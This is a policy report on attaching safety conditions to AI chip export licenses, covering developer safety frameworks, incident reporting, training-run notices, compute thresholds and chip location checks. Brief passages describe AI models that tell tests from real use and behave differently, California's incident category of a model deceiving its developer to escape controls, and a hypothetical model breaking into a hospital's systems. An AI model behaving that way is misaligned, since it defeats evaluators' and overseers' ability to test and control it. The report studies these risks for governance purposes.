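Before a developer can plan its tests and responses, it has to name the dangers it will watch for and set a capability threshold for each. A threshold describes the model abilities that would require the developer to add protections.

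A developer could instead set thresholds by computing power or estimated risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that capabilities are a better guide to danger than computing power and easier to measure than risk, but a less direct measure of the final harm.

G42 published its framework in February 2025, with help from METR and SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. The framework initially covers two dangers, biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could enable someone "with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, or help design a much more damaging one. It crosses the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that could cause critical damage.

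G42 tests its models in two stages. It first runs public and in-house benchmarks. If its model scores lower than another company's model that is known to be below the threshold, G42 presumes its own is too. Otherwise it runs deeper tests, using fine-tuning, software tools and carefully written prompts to overcome refusals and bring out the model's full abilities. The presumption saves a company behind the leaders a lot of work, but it relies on someone else's test of the other model and on benchmark scores being a good guide to dangerous ability.

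The results determine which of four deployment levels and four security levels apply. At deployment level 2, for example, even a determined user should not be able to get weapons advice reliably. G42 must restrict the model's release if it cannot reach the required deployment level, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the required security level.

Some of this would be hard to enforce as written. The stated goals of security levels 3 and 4 are almost identical because both call for protection against concerted, state-backed attempts to steal the weights. An inspector could not tell from those goals which level a data center had reached.

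### Did G42 keep its promises?

G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) partly answers this question. G42 published the report in October, as it had promised to do every year. The company described risk assessments before development and before release, a committee that reviews its most advanced models, and an anonymous hotline run by an outside firm. It said 92% of full-time employees had completed basic training.

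G42 did not report how any model had performed against the biological or cyber threshold. The benchmarks it described in most detail concern Arabic text and clinical models, and it was still developing tests for high-risk and adversarial uses. It had also promised annual outside audits, which it still said it "will conduct." The first was not yet overdue, because G42 had published the framework only eight months earlier.

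These gaps do not show that G42 broke its framework. The company had promised to send detailed evaluation results to its own governance board and executives at least every six months, and it may have done so. But outsiders could not tell from the transparency report whether G42 had tested any model for the ability to help someone make a pathogen.

G42's documents are also inconsistent about what the framework covers. The transparency report and the February 2025 announcement both list autonomous decision-making among the risks with thresholds, but the company's online summary describes autonomous operation only as a possible future addition. A supplier that required G42 to "follow its framework" would have to specify which text it meant.

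### From voluntary promises to law

G42 wrote its framework to keep a promise it made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks. Four more joined later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had not published one, including the Technology Innovation Institute, which is also based in Abu Dhabi. Because the promise was voluntary, nobody could penalize the institute for not keeping it.

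California's SB 53 requires some developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York and California require identical frameworks and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Both definitions cover a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

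Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework with measurable risk levels. Signatories may continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must complete a full assessment before release and update the report on their most capable models at least every six months.

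| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who must have a framework? | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train models above 10^26 FLOP | Large developers, defined much as in California | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP |
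| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if death is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the reports? | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

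The California figures come from a comparison in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and the New York penalties from Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

The choice of threshold strongly affects which chip buyers are covered. At full speed, the 20,000 chips in the earlier example would need more than six weeks to reach 10^26 FLOP but less than five days to reach 10^25. California's revenue test also leaves out a new company with little income, however many chips its government has bought for it.

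These laws may not reach a developer that does no business in California, New York or Europe, but a chip license could. The United States has no equivalent federal law that BIS could copy into a license, and Wiley notes that New York's act is in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single national standard. But BIS could use the wording of California's law, which already binds the largest American developers. That would help answer the complaint that it was asking more of foreign companies than of American ones.

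### Three draft conditions

A supplier could require a developer to publish a safety framework, to follow the framework it publishes, or to undergo outside testing. The wording and notice periods below are illustrative.

| Condition | What the license might say | What is a breach? | Who could prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | "Before training a model above 10^26 FLOP on these chips, the developer will publish a safety framework and keep it public." | The framework is missing | Anyone with internet access |
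| Publish and follow | "The framework will set a measurable threshold, a test and a required safeguard for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The developer will follow it, publish test results at each release, and give 60 days' notice before weakening it." | The text falls short, or the developer skips a test or safeguard | Anyone, for the text and missing results; an employee or auditor, for what happened inside |
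| Outside evaluation | "At least 30 days before release, the developer will give an approved evaluator full access to the model, including a version trained not to refuse requests. It will release the model only after the evaluator confirms that the required safeguards work." | The developer releases the model without confirmation, or gives the evaluator a different model | Anyone, for a missing confirmation; the evaluator or an employee, for a switched model |

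Under the publishing condition, the operator in the earlier example could post a framework and sell its untested model the same day without breaching the condition. If the operator had to follow a framework with a biological threshold like G42's, the sale would be a breach, but the supplier might not find out until someone noticed that the operator had published no test results. Under the outside-evaluation condition, the supplier would be able to see on the day of release that the confirmation was missing.

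If the outside-evaluation condition only required a developer to "submit to evaluation," the developer could receive a damning report and release the model anyway. Belfield describes a fuller version for domestic law, in which regulators decide whether to authorize release and can demand more tests, more safeguards or further training. A foreign developer would probably find it much harder to accept such a decision from BIS than from its own government.

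Outside tests can also miss dangers. Some models can now distinguish a test from real use and behave differently, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press notice about an international scientific review. A confirmation is therefore good evidence that a test took place but weaker evidence that the model is safe. The supplier would also have to decide who may evaluate models and how to keep evaluators independent of the companies they test.

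### Would recipients only comply on paper?

A recipient could meet the publishing condition in an afternoon by filling in a template. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a free one, based mainly on the EU code, with sample text and blanks. It is meant to help companies write serious policies, but a careless company could also use it.

Even leading AI companies make few safety commitments that outsiders could hold them to. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. G42 came third with 24%, though Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, which had helped write G42's framework. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and all scored below 25% on stating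 how much risk they would tolerate. In July 2026, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which rates AI companies and is published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, described the newer frameworks as fuller but still having "weak teeth."

These scores rate documents, and a company may be more or less careful than its framework suggests. On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored best. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders may have something to learn from smaller companies, or that smaller companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42, for example, scored 90% on outside audits for promising to have them every year, and the score did not require it to have completed one.

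Published promises are still useful because outsiders can compare them with what a company does. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI, an American developer, released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its evaluations, although the company had committed to sharing the results. xAI's draft framework also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyber abilities, and the final framework, published in August 2025, omitted them.

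SB 53 enforces a developer's own safety framework with a fine of up to $1 million for violating it, though Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. A chip license could carry a much larger penalty, since a developer waiting for thousands of chips has far more than $1 million at stake.

If a company writes its own safety framework and loses chips for breaking it, its lawyers will advise it to promise as little as possible. The supplier therefore has to set a minimum standard for frameworks before it penalizes companies for breaking them. It can draw that standard from existing frameworks, because one that combined the best provision any company had adopted on each criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median.

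The standard should also let developers change their frameworks. Meta's original framework covered cyber, chemical and biological risks, and its newer *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds loss of control. A license tied to the original text would have discouraged that improvement. Requiring notice only when a developer weakens its framework avoids this problem, although the developer and the licensing authority may disagree about which changes weaken it.

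The objection that companies would comply only on paper is therefore strong against a condition that only requires them to publish a safety framework, but much weaker against one that also requires them to follow it. The second condition looks like the best starting point for most large buyers. Requiring outside evaluation is worth the burden for the few models that might be the first to gain a new dangerous ability.

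### Incident reports

Developers use a framework to describe what they plan to do and an incident report to tell an authority that something has gone wrong. The duty to report incidents needs its own definition and deadline, and protection for those who report.

California's definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. It covers theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test of that behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which nobody is known to have been hurt, might not qualify. The EU code includes serious cyberattacks and allows five days for a first report, but it is unclear whether the AI Act covers such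 a case.

A license condition could define incidents by the type of event, whether or not anyone died. It might cover any case in which a model enters another organization's systems without authorization, any theft of model weights, and any serious failure of the safeguards that the framework requires. New York's form would be a reasonable template for the first report, since it requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

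The developer could report incidents to its own government, to the supplier state or to both. G42 has promised to give the UAE government more detailed information than it gives its industry partners, but it has made no similar promise to the United States. A recipient government might accept a rule that its own authority receives every report and passes on those that affect other countries. The supplier would then depend on that authority to be prompt and candid, even when an incident embarrassed a national company.

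A developer that could lose chips by reporting an incident has a reason to hide it. Suppose its model breaks into a foreign hospital's computers while the developer is waiting for $100 million worth of chips. If reporting the incident carries a 50% chance of losing the order, reporting costs $50 million on average. If outsiders would discover a hidden incident only one time in ten, the penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $500 million to make hiding more expensive than reporting, so a $1 million fine would make almost no difference.

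The supplier can change that calculation by making it less risky to report. It could promise to count concealment against a license, but never a prompt and complete report by itself. The promise can't be unlimited, because a supplier that learns of stolen weights may need to pause shipments until the developer has fixed its security. The promise would be more believable if the office that receives reports were separate from the one that grants licenses.

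The supplier can also make hidden incidents easier to discover. In the hospital example, raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 50% would cut the necessary penalty from $500 million to $100 million. The public will be able to report incidents to New York's new office, and California protects employees who disclose catastrophic dangers. G42's hotline is open to employees, partners and other outsiders, but the reports go to the company, which can keep them private.

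Developers that operate in several places may have to report the same incident several times, each by a different deadline. New York's office can approve federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. A supplier could likewise accept a report a developer has already filed under a comparable law.

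### When the operator only rents out computing

An export license binds the company that receives the chips, and that company may never train a model. If the license required a safety framework, a cloud provider that trains no models could only describe models it had not built and might not be allowed to see. It could not test them meaningfully without access to them. Some cloud providers also train their own models, and a customer would have good reason not to show its unreleased work to a competitor.

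The developer should therefore have to publish a safety framework, test its models and report incidents involving them. The operator would have to write these duties into its rental contracts, confirm that each large customer has a published framework, and stop serving a customer once the supplier finds a breach. The operator would also have to report incidents in its own data center, such as a break-in, but would not have to judge whether a test was good enough.

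G42 already uses contracts in a similar way. Its "flow-down requirements" can restrict how customers use its models and require them to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. Such clauses are therefore familiar in a chip-importing country, but G42's terms apply to companies that obtain a model from it, and customers who rent chips might not accept them.

Contracts become much harder to enforce when the rental ends. A developer could train a model in Malaysia, copy the weights to a data center elsewhere and release them without the promised test, when the Malaysian operator no longer has any access to cut off. The supplier would have to make the developer sign a direct undertaking that lasts beyond the rental, and bar it from other licensed data centers if it breaks that undertaking. A developer could also stay below the threshold at each of two operators by splitting its training between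 them, so the threshold has to apply to the developer's total.

Small computing jobs are harder to cover. Gomes points out that a customer can remove a published model's safeguards with so little computing that EU guidelines do not treat the customer as the model's provider. A license threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss that work too. A threshold low enough to catch it would require thousands of customers to publish safety frameworks, though most of them pose no unusual danger. For these customers, it is more realistic to ban harmful uses in the rental contract and to hold liable anyone who deploys a modified model that causes harm.

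## Could chip buyers be made to report computing use and large training runs?

An authority cannot learn from a safety framework or an incident report that a developer is about to train a large new model.

Two reporting duties could fill this gap. One is a computing-use report, in which the operator states how much of its chips' time over a past period went to training, how much went to answering users' requests, and for which customers. The other is a training-run notification, in which the developer gives notice of a particular model's training, possibly before it begins.

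Suppose an operator with 20,000 chips reports that 60% of its computing last quarter went to one customer's training. The authority learns that a lot of training took place, but not whether the customer built one large model or thirty small ones. A notification of a large training run would show which, but it would not cover the other 40%, which the same customer might be using to run thousands of AI agents.

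Reports on computing use can help prevent chip diversion and regulate how buyers develop and deploy AI. A duty to announce training runs serves only the second purpose.

US officials have already asked for some of this information. The 2024 terms for approved data centers included a use report every six months. BIS guidance from 2025 also made sellers ask about training. A license may be necessary if the seller knows that the chips will train models for companies from D:5 countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. But that guidance depends on who the customer is, so a seller has no reason to report a large run by anyone else.

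### Three models for a reporting duty

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from American developers of the most advanced models. In January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September, it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would have had to say whether it planned a training run above 10^26 operations in the next six months. It would also have had to report plans to acquire a computing cluster with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second.

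BIS would then have asked about the security of the training process, who owned and held the model weights, and the results of safety tests. Companies would have had 30 days to answer. BIS expected the rule to apply to at most 15 companies and to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* listed the rule as unfinished in November 2024, and President Trump revoked the order two months later.

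The same order led to a proposal about foreign customers of American cloud companies. Under Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a cloud provider would have had to report any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model with the potential to aid cyberattacks. The Commerce Department would have set the technical threshold separately. The report would have included:

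- the customer's name, address, ultimate owner, payment details and internet addresses
- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- the expected start and end dates
- the main model of chip
- how the customer protected its model weights, and any thefts or similar breaches in the past four years.

American providers would also have had to collect these reports from foreign resellers and cut off any that persistently failed to comply. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about the effects on users' privacy and commercial information. ITIF, a technology policy institute, shared the aim of stopping foreign hackers but expected the proposed methods to be ineffective (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024).

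The Commerce Department's proposed rule had not taken effect by March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. When President Trump revoked the 2023 order, he ended the mandate for the training reports, but the requirement to check foreign customers' identities was based on a separate order from January 2021.

The European Union already requires developers to report large training runs. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10^25 FLOP of training compute, the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk, or of learning that the model will reach it. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so they usually know before training ends. A developer may argue that its model is an exception to the presumption.

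| | US developer rule (proposed) | US cloud-customer rule (proposed) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | American companies and anyone located in the United States | American cloud providers, including on behalf of foreign resellers | Developers that put models on the EU market |
| Trigger | 10^26 operations in a run, or a very large cluster | A threshold the Commerce Department would set | 10^25 FLOP in total |
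| Deadline | Quarterly, covering the next six months | 15 days after the deal, or 30 if a reseller is involved | Two weeks after the developer knows |
| Recipient | BIS | Commerce Department | European Commission |

None of the three would reach a Malaysian company that buys its own chips, trains a model on them and sells it only in Southeast Asia. A chip license could, because the company would accept the reporting duty in return for the chips. The supplier would also not need new powers over cloud services, such as those Congress has been considering in the Remote Access Security Act. That bill would let BIS regulate foreign customers' remote use of controlled items, according to Latham & Watkins. The House passed it in January 2026, but it still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature at that point, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security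 Act* (2026).

### Which operators could reach each threshold?

The answer depends on how quickly a given number of chips can complete a run. Nvidia's H100 has a theoretical peak of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800 (990 × 16). BIS's rental limit of 12,000,000 TPP is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s.

Chips do not sustain their peak speed in training, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. Meta reported reaching 38% to 43% of the peak when it trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 H100s. At 40%, each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. For 760 chips and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the time is:

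10^25 ÷ (760 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 381 days.

The same calculation gives these times for other installations:

| H100s | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 760 | 381 days | 10.4 years |
| 3,200 | 90 days | 2.5 years |
| 20,000 | 14 days | 145 days |
| 32,000 | 9 days | 90 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |

The report's earlier times for 20,000 chips are shorter because they are based on more powerful chips running at full speed. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 performs twice as fast, could cut the times in this table by up to half.

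Belfield notes that the most capable systems take months to train. If 90 days is a practical limit, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP affects operators with at least about 3,200 H100s, and a threshold of 10^26 affects those with at least about 32,000. An operator with 760 chips, BIS's rental limit, could not reach either threshold in that time. The rental limit works as a restriction on particular customers, but if a supplier used it to decide who must announce training runs, many operators with no runs large enough to announce would have to file paperwork.

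An operator that received 35,000 chips, the maximum under the Gulf approvals of November 2025, could reach 10^26 FLOP in 83 days even at H100 speed. Blackwell chips are faster. A notification duty would most naturally apply to buyers of this size.

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss some dangerous models from smaller buyers. The operator in the pathogen example used half of its 20,000 chips for training. If those 10,000 chips were H100s, they would take 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP but more than nine months to reach 10^26. Even a threshold of 10^25 could miss a specialized biology model. The 2023 order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The same 10,000 chips could reach that in seven hours.

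Given these training times, the existing deadlines are also too slow for the largest operators. Under the proposed American rule, a company with 100,000 H100s could have decided on April 16, the day after a quarterly notice was due, to start a training run, and finished it before the next notice was due on July 15. A European developer with the same chips could pass 10^25 FLOP and finish training within the two weeks it has to notify the Commission. If the authority is supposed to ask questions before a model exists, the developer has to give notice a fixed time before training starts.

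### What does a training threshold miss?

Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the use of computing thresholds in BIS's proposed reporting rule. Researchers disagree about where to set a threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four gave none. The other four would prohibit training at levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. One would require licensing or monitoring from 10^22 FLOP, which three H100s could reach in about 90 days.

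Some of the gaps come from how a rule counts computing. Developers now follow the main training run, or pre-training, with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total exceeds 10^26, but neither stage does. The proposed American rule defined training to include reinforcement learning, but it applied its 10^26 threshold to a single "training run," so the developer might have claimed that the two stages were separate runs. The EU's rule avoids this dispute by counting all the computing used to train the model.

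Reinforcement learning also makes it easier to split a run among several operators, because chips need to exchange model updates less often, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains. If four operators each host a quarter of a 2 × 10^25 FLOP run, each sees only 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Four competing companies might not count as linked data centers under BIS's rental rule, as Morrison Foerster describes it. The developer knows the total, so it should be the one to give notice.

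A model's abilities also depend on how much computing people devote to using it, a problem that better drafting cannot fix. A developer can let a finished model reason for longer, try a problem many times and keep the best answer, or work through a team of agents. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 with enough computing at the time of use. The figures are illustrative, not measured, but if they are roughly right, the developer could stay well below both the American and the European thresholds. Ansari found that none of the EU, US and British approaches imposed a duty based on computing at the time of use.

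*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a ratio of about 1 to 4 between computing for training models and computing for running them, and predicts that running them will take a growing share. At that ratio, training notices would leave out about 80% of the chips' computing. A computing-use report would include that 80%, at least as part of a total.

Distillation creates another gap, because it can give a smaller model abilities similar to a stronger one's for much less computing. Fine-tuning an existing model takes even less computing, typically under 1% of the amount used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Even for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that is less than 10^24 FLOP.

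Both duties become less effective over time as models take less computing to train and less money to use. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, as in the earlier example, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take less than 10^25 in just over two years. The price of using models has fallen even faster, with Gomes citing estimates of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, and about 40-fold for mid-range tests. At 40-fold, work that costs $1 million this year would cost $25,000 next year, and could be hard to tell apart from the work of thousands of ordinary customers in a use report.

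The supplier could lower its reporting threshold as training becomes more efficient. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel do this whenever a new model matches the best earlier ones with less computing. The European Commission can already change its threshold without a new law. But each tenfold reduction would also cover operators with a tenth as much computing power. At 10^24 FLOP, a company with 320 H100s could cross the threshold in 90 days, and most such companies would be building harmless products.

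A training threshold is therefore a poor measure of danger, but an authority can still use it to decide which training runs to ask about. Ansari similarly calls thresholds useful for initial screening but insufficient by themselves. The first developer to build a model with a new dangerous ability will probably still need a great deal of computing, even if its imitators do not. For screening, 10^25 FLOP is a better trigger than 10^26 because it covers mid-sized buyers like the one in the pathogen example, and a short notice is a small burden for them.

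### What would the notice contain?

A license condition could combine notices from the developer with reports from the operator. The periods and amounts below are illustrative.

| When? | Who reports? | What do they report? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before a run expected to bring the model's total above 10^25 FLOP | Developer | Its name and owner, the data centers involved, the expected computing within a range, the dates, and when it will test for dangerous abilities |
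| 7 days after a major change | Developer | A new site, a new owner, or an increase that moves the run into a higher range |
| 15 days after training ends | Developer | Total computing, including reinforcement learning; whether the model learned from another company's model; and whether the planned tests took place |
| Every quarter | Operator | Computing used for training, for running models and for other work, with separate figures for each large customer |

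The duty to report a major change matters because developers change their plans during training. In one example from the American cloud proposal, a run began below the threshold but became reportable after the parties adjusted the training or learned more about the model's abilities. A developer whose model improves faster than expected should not be able to rely on its original estimate.

An operator can use the rental records it already keeps for billing to check whether a customer could have crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold, without looking at the customer's model. Reaching the threshold takes about 117,000 H100-days (one H100 working for one day) at peak 16-bit speed, or half that in 8-bit arithmetic. A customer that rented 500 H100s for 90 days used 45,000 H100-days and could not have reached the threshold on those chips. The operator would only need to ask larger customers whether they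 had given notice.

The quarterly report should give only totals. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests to a model intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs. Monitoring requests would also take much more work, because a data center may host a few large training runs a year but answer millions of requests a day. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from such rules.

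The developer can protect many of its trade secrets by leaving them out of its report. An authority does not need the model's design, training data or source code to know that a large run is coming. It could accept a range, such as 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, instead of an exact figure. It also has no safety reason to collect payment details and internet addresses, which the American cloud proposal included to help identify hackers.

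Some sensitive information would remain, so the law would have to restrict who could see it. BIS called the information in its proposed developer reports "extremely sensitive" and promised to keep it confidential under the Defense Production Act. The act lets the president override confidentiality if withholding the information would harm national defense. An American company might accept that exception, but a foreign one would have reason to fear that officials would use it to help an American competitor.

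As with incident reports, the developer could instead send the full notice to an authority in its own country, which would give BIS only a receipt with the date and the range. This would keep most commercial details within that country, but BIS would again depend on the authority's candor. If the two governments created a neutral international body, it could hold the notices for both.

### Safety measure or commercial intelligence?

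Suppose a developer in the Gulf gives notice that it will train a model with about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, using 40,000 H100s for 90 days from March 1. An American competitor that saw the notice could estimate roughly how much the developer was spending and infer that a new model might go on sale in the summer. It could then release its own model earlier, or offer the developer's largest customers long contracts in May.

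Governments could also use the information for industrial policy. BIS justified its proposed rule for American developers partly by the need to keep the defense industry internationally competitive. It wanted to know whether it should "stimulate development" of advanced models. If BIS collected the same information abroad, the agency that decides whether foreign companies get more chips would also learn which of them were catching up.

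Exporters' records show how many chips they have delivered, and developers often publicize their data centers. But neither source reliably shows when a particular training run will start or how large it will be. Because those details are secret, advance notice of them would be useful to a safety authority and also valuable to a competitor.

However, advance notice would give the authority one of its few chances to act before a dangerous model exists. With 30 days' notice, it could ask how the developer will test whether the model can help with biological weapons and where the weights will be stored. If the answers were poor, it could arrange outside testing or warn other governments. Belfield suggests that the notice requirement could expand so that developers must submit a risk assessment before training, and eventually get official approval for each run, as with rocket launches. Requiring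 approval would give the authority much more power to prevent harm, but it would also let a supplier state delay a foreign competitor's model.

The EU's rule is some evidence that companies can tolerate reporting to a foreign government. American developers that sell models in Europe have to notify the Commission when a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, even though the EU wants to build up its own AI industry. The comparison is imperfect, because the Commission regulates models sold in its own market and cannot cut off the developers' chips. BIS would be asking for notice of models that might never be sold in the United States.

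Whether the notice serves safety depends mostly on what officials do with it. If BIS filed it away or passed it to trade officials, the developer would bear a commercial risk with no gain in safety. A supplier country could show that its purpose was safety by sending the notices to a separate office that may use them only to ask about testing, security and accidents. It could also require the same notice from its own developers, as the United States planned to do in 2024. American companies no longer had to report once the order was revoked, so a foreign buyer could reasonably ask why it should.

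## What can an outsider verify, and how much must it see?

A promise not to resell chips or a notice about a training run is of little use if nobody can check it. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rated ten checks that the United States could put into use within about a year. They based the ratings on their own judgment rather than on trials. Most of the checks concern diversion, and none involves testing a model.

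### Registries and physical counts

To confirm that exported chips are still at an approved site, an inspector needs a list of the chips that should be there. BIS's export records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, but its general record-keeping rules do not require an inventory of what the buyer still holds. A chip registry like the one Belfield proposed would provide the inspector's list if it also recorded each chip's site.

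Public information is not enough to locate most AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but its search for large data centers located only 15% of the chips. Satellites reliably detect data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

With a registry, inspectors can test a sample. If 1,000 of an operator's 20,000 chips were missing, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only 200 were missing, inspectors would need to sample about 300 chips for the same chance.

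Inspectors need to check that sampled machines work, not just read their serial numbers. Ideally, they would also have each chip prove its identity cryptographically. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme replaced servers that had already left with non-working copies that had the maker's labels and serial-number stickers.

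Even a count of genuine chips proves only where they were that day. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Surprise visits make this harder. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a US embassy or similar office. Data centers already replace failed chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study, so removing a few more should cause little disruption.

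Avellar and Grunewald rate site visits as highly effective but invasive, because inspectors see the building's layout, equipment and security. A live video tour costs less and reveals less, but someone could fake it with AI. Neither check shows who is using the chips or for what.

### Location by signal timing

An official can also check a chip's location without visiting it. Satellite navigation works poorly for this because its signals are too weak to get through data-center walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The leading alternative measures how quickly a chip responds to a message:

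1. The chip's maker records its cryptographic identity, and a registry lists its approved site.
2. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable number.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
4. The landmark multiplies the round-trip time by the speed of light and halves the result. The chip cannot be farther away than that.
5. Other landmarks repeat the measurement. Each result gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.
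6. If a chip does not respond, or responds too slowly for its approved site, officials investigate.

If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives a valid response in four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away, because light travels only about 1,200 km round trip in that time. China is more than 1,500 km away, so the chip cannot be there. A slow response would be less informative, because a busy network can delay a signal from a nearby chip.

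The method typically places a chip within tens to hundreds of miles. That is precise enough to show that a chip in Malaysia is not in China, but Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. A landmark in Hanoi would need to receive the chip's response in under a millisecond to rule out China.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The highest yearly estimate equals the price of 500 chips at about $25,000 each. Researchers have demonstrated a basic version on H100s. Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

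A passed check proves that a device holding the right key was within a certain distance. It does not cover chips in transit, in storage or offline, and does not show who is renting them. An attacker with physical access and specialized equipment might also extract the key and use it in a decoy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they would still deter large smuggling operations, which would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips.

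*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) tests a way to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead of stored keys. A program makes parts of a chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they finish serves as a fingerprint. In tests on 24 H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time. Because the tests covered so few chips, the true error rate for paired runs could be as high as 1.5%, or about 300 errors in a check of 20,000 chips.

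Timing is a harder problem for this method. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. A 1% variation in that time is 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to travel more than 4,000 km and back. Tee and Happel consider the method a proof of concept that needs more work on scale, stability and security.

Checking a chip's location by signal timing reveals little about the recipient's business. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more private version, in which the chip measures its distance from a landmark and reports only that it is in a permitted area.

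### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification for exported AI chips. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* then proposed adding a chip-security section to a larger House bill. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Act would be part of a package of changes to the Senate's annual defense bill.

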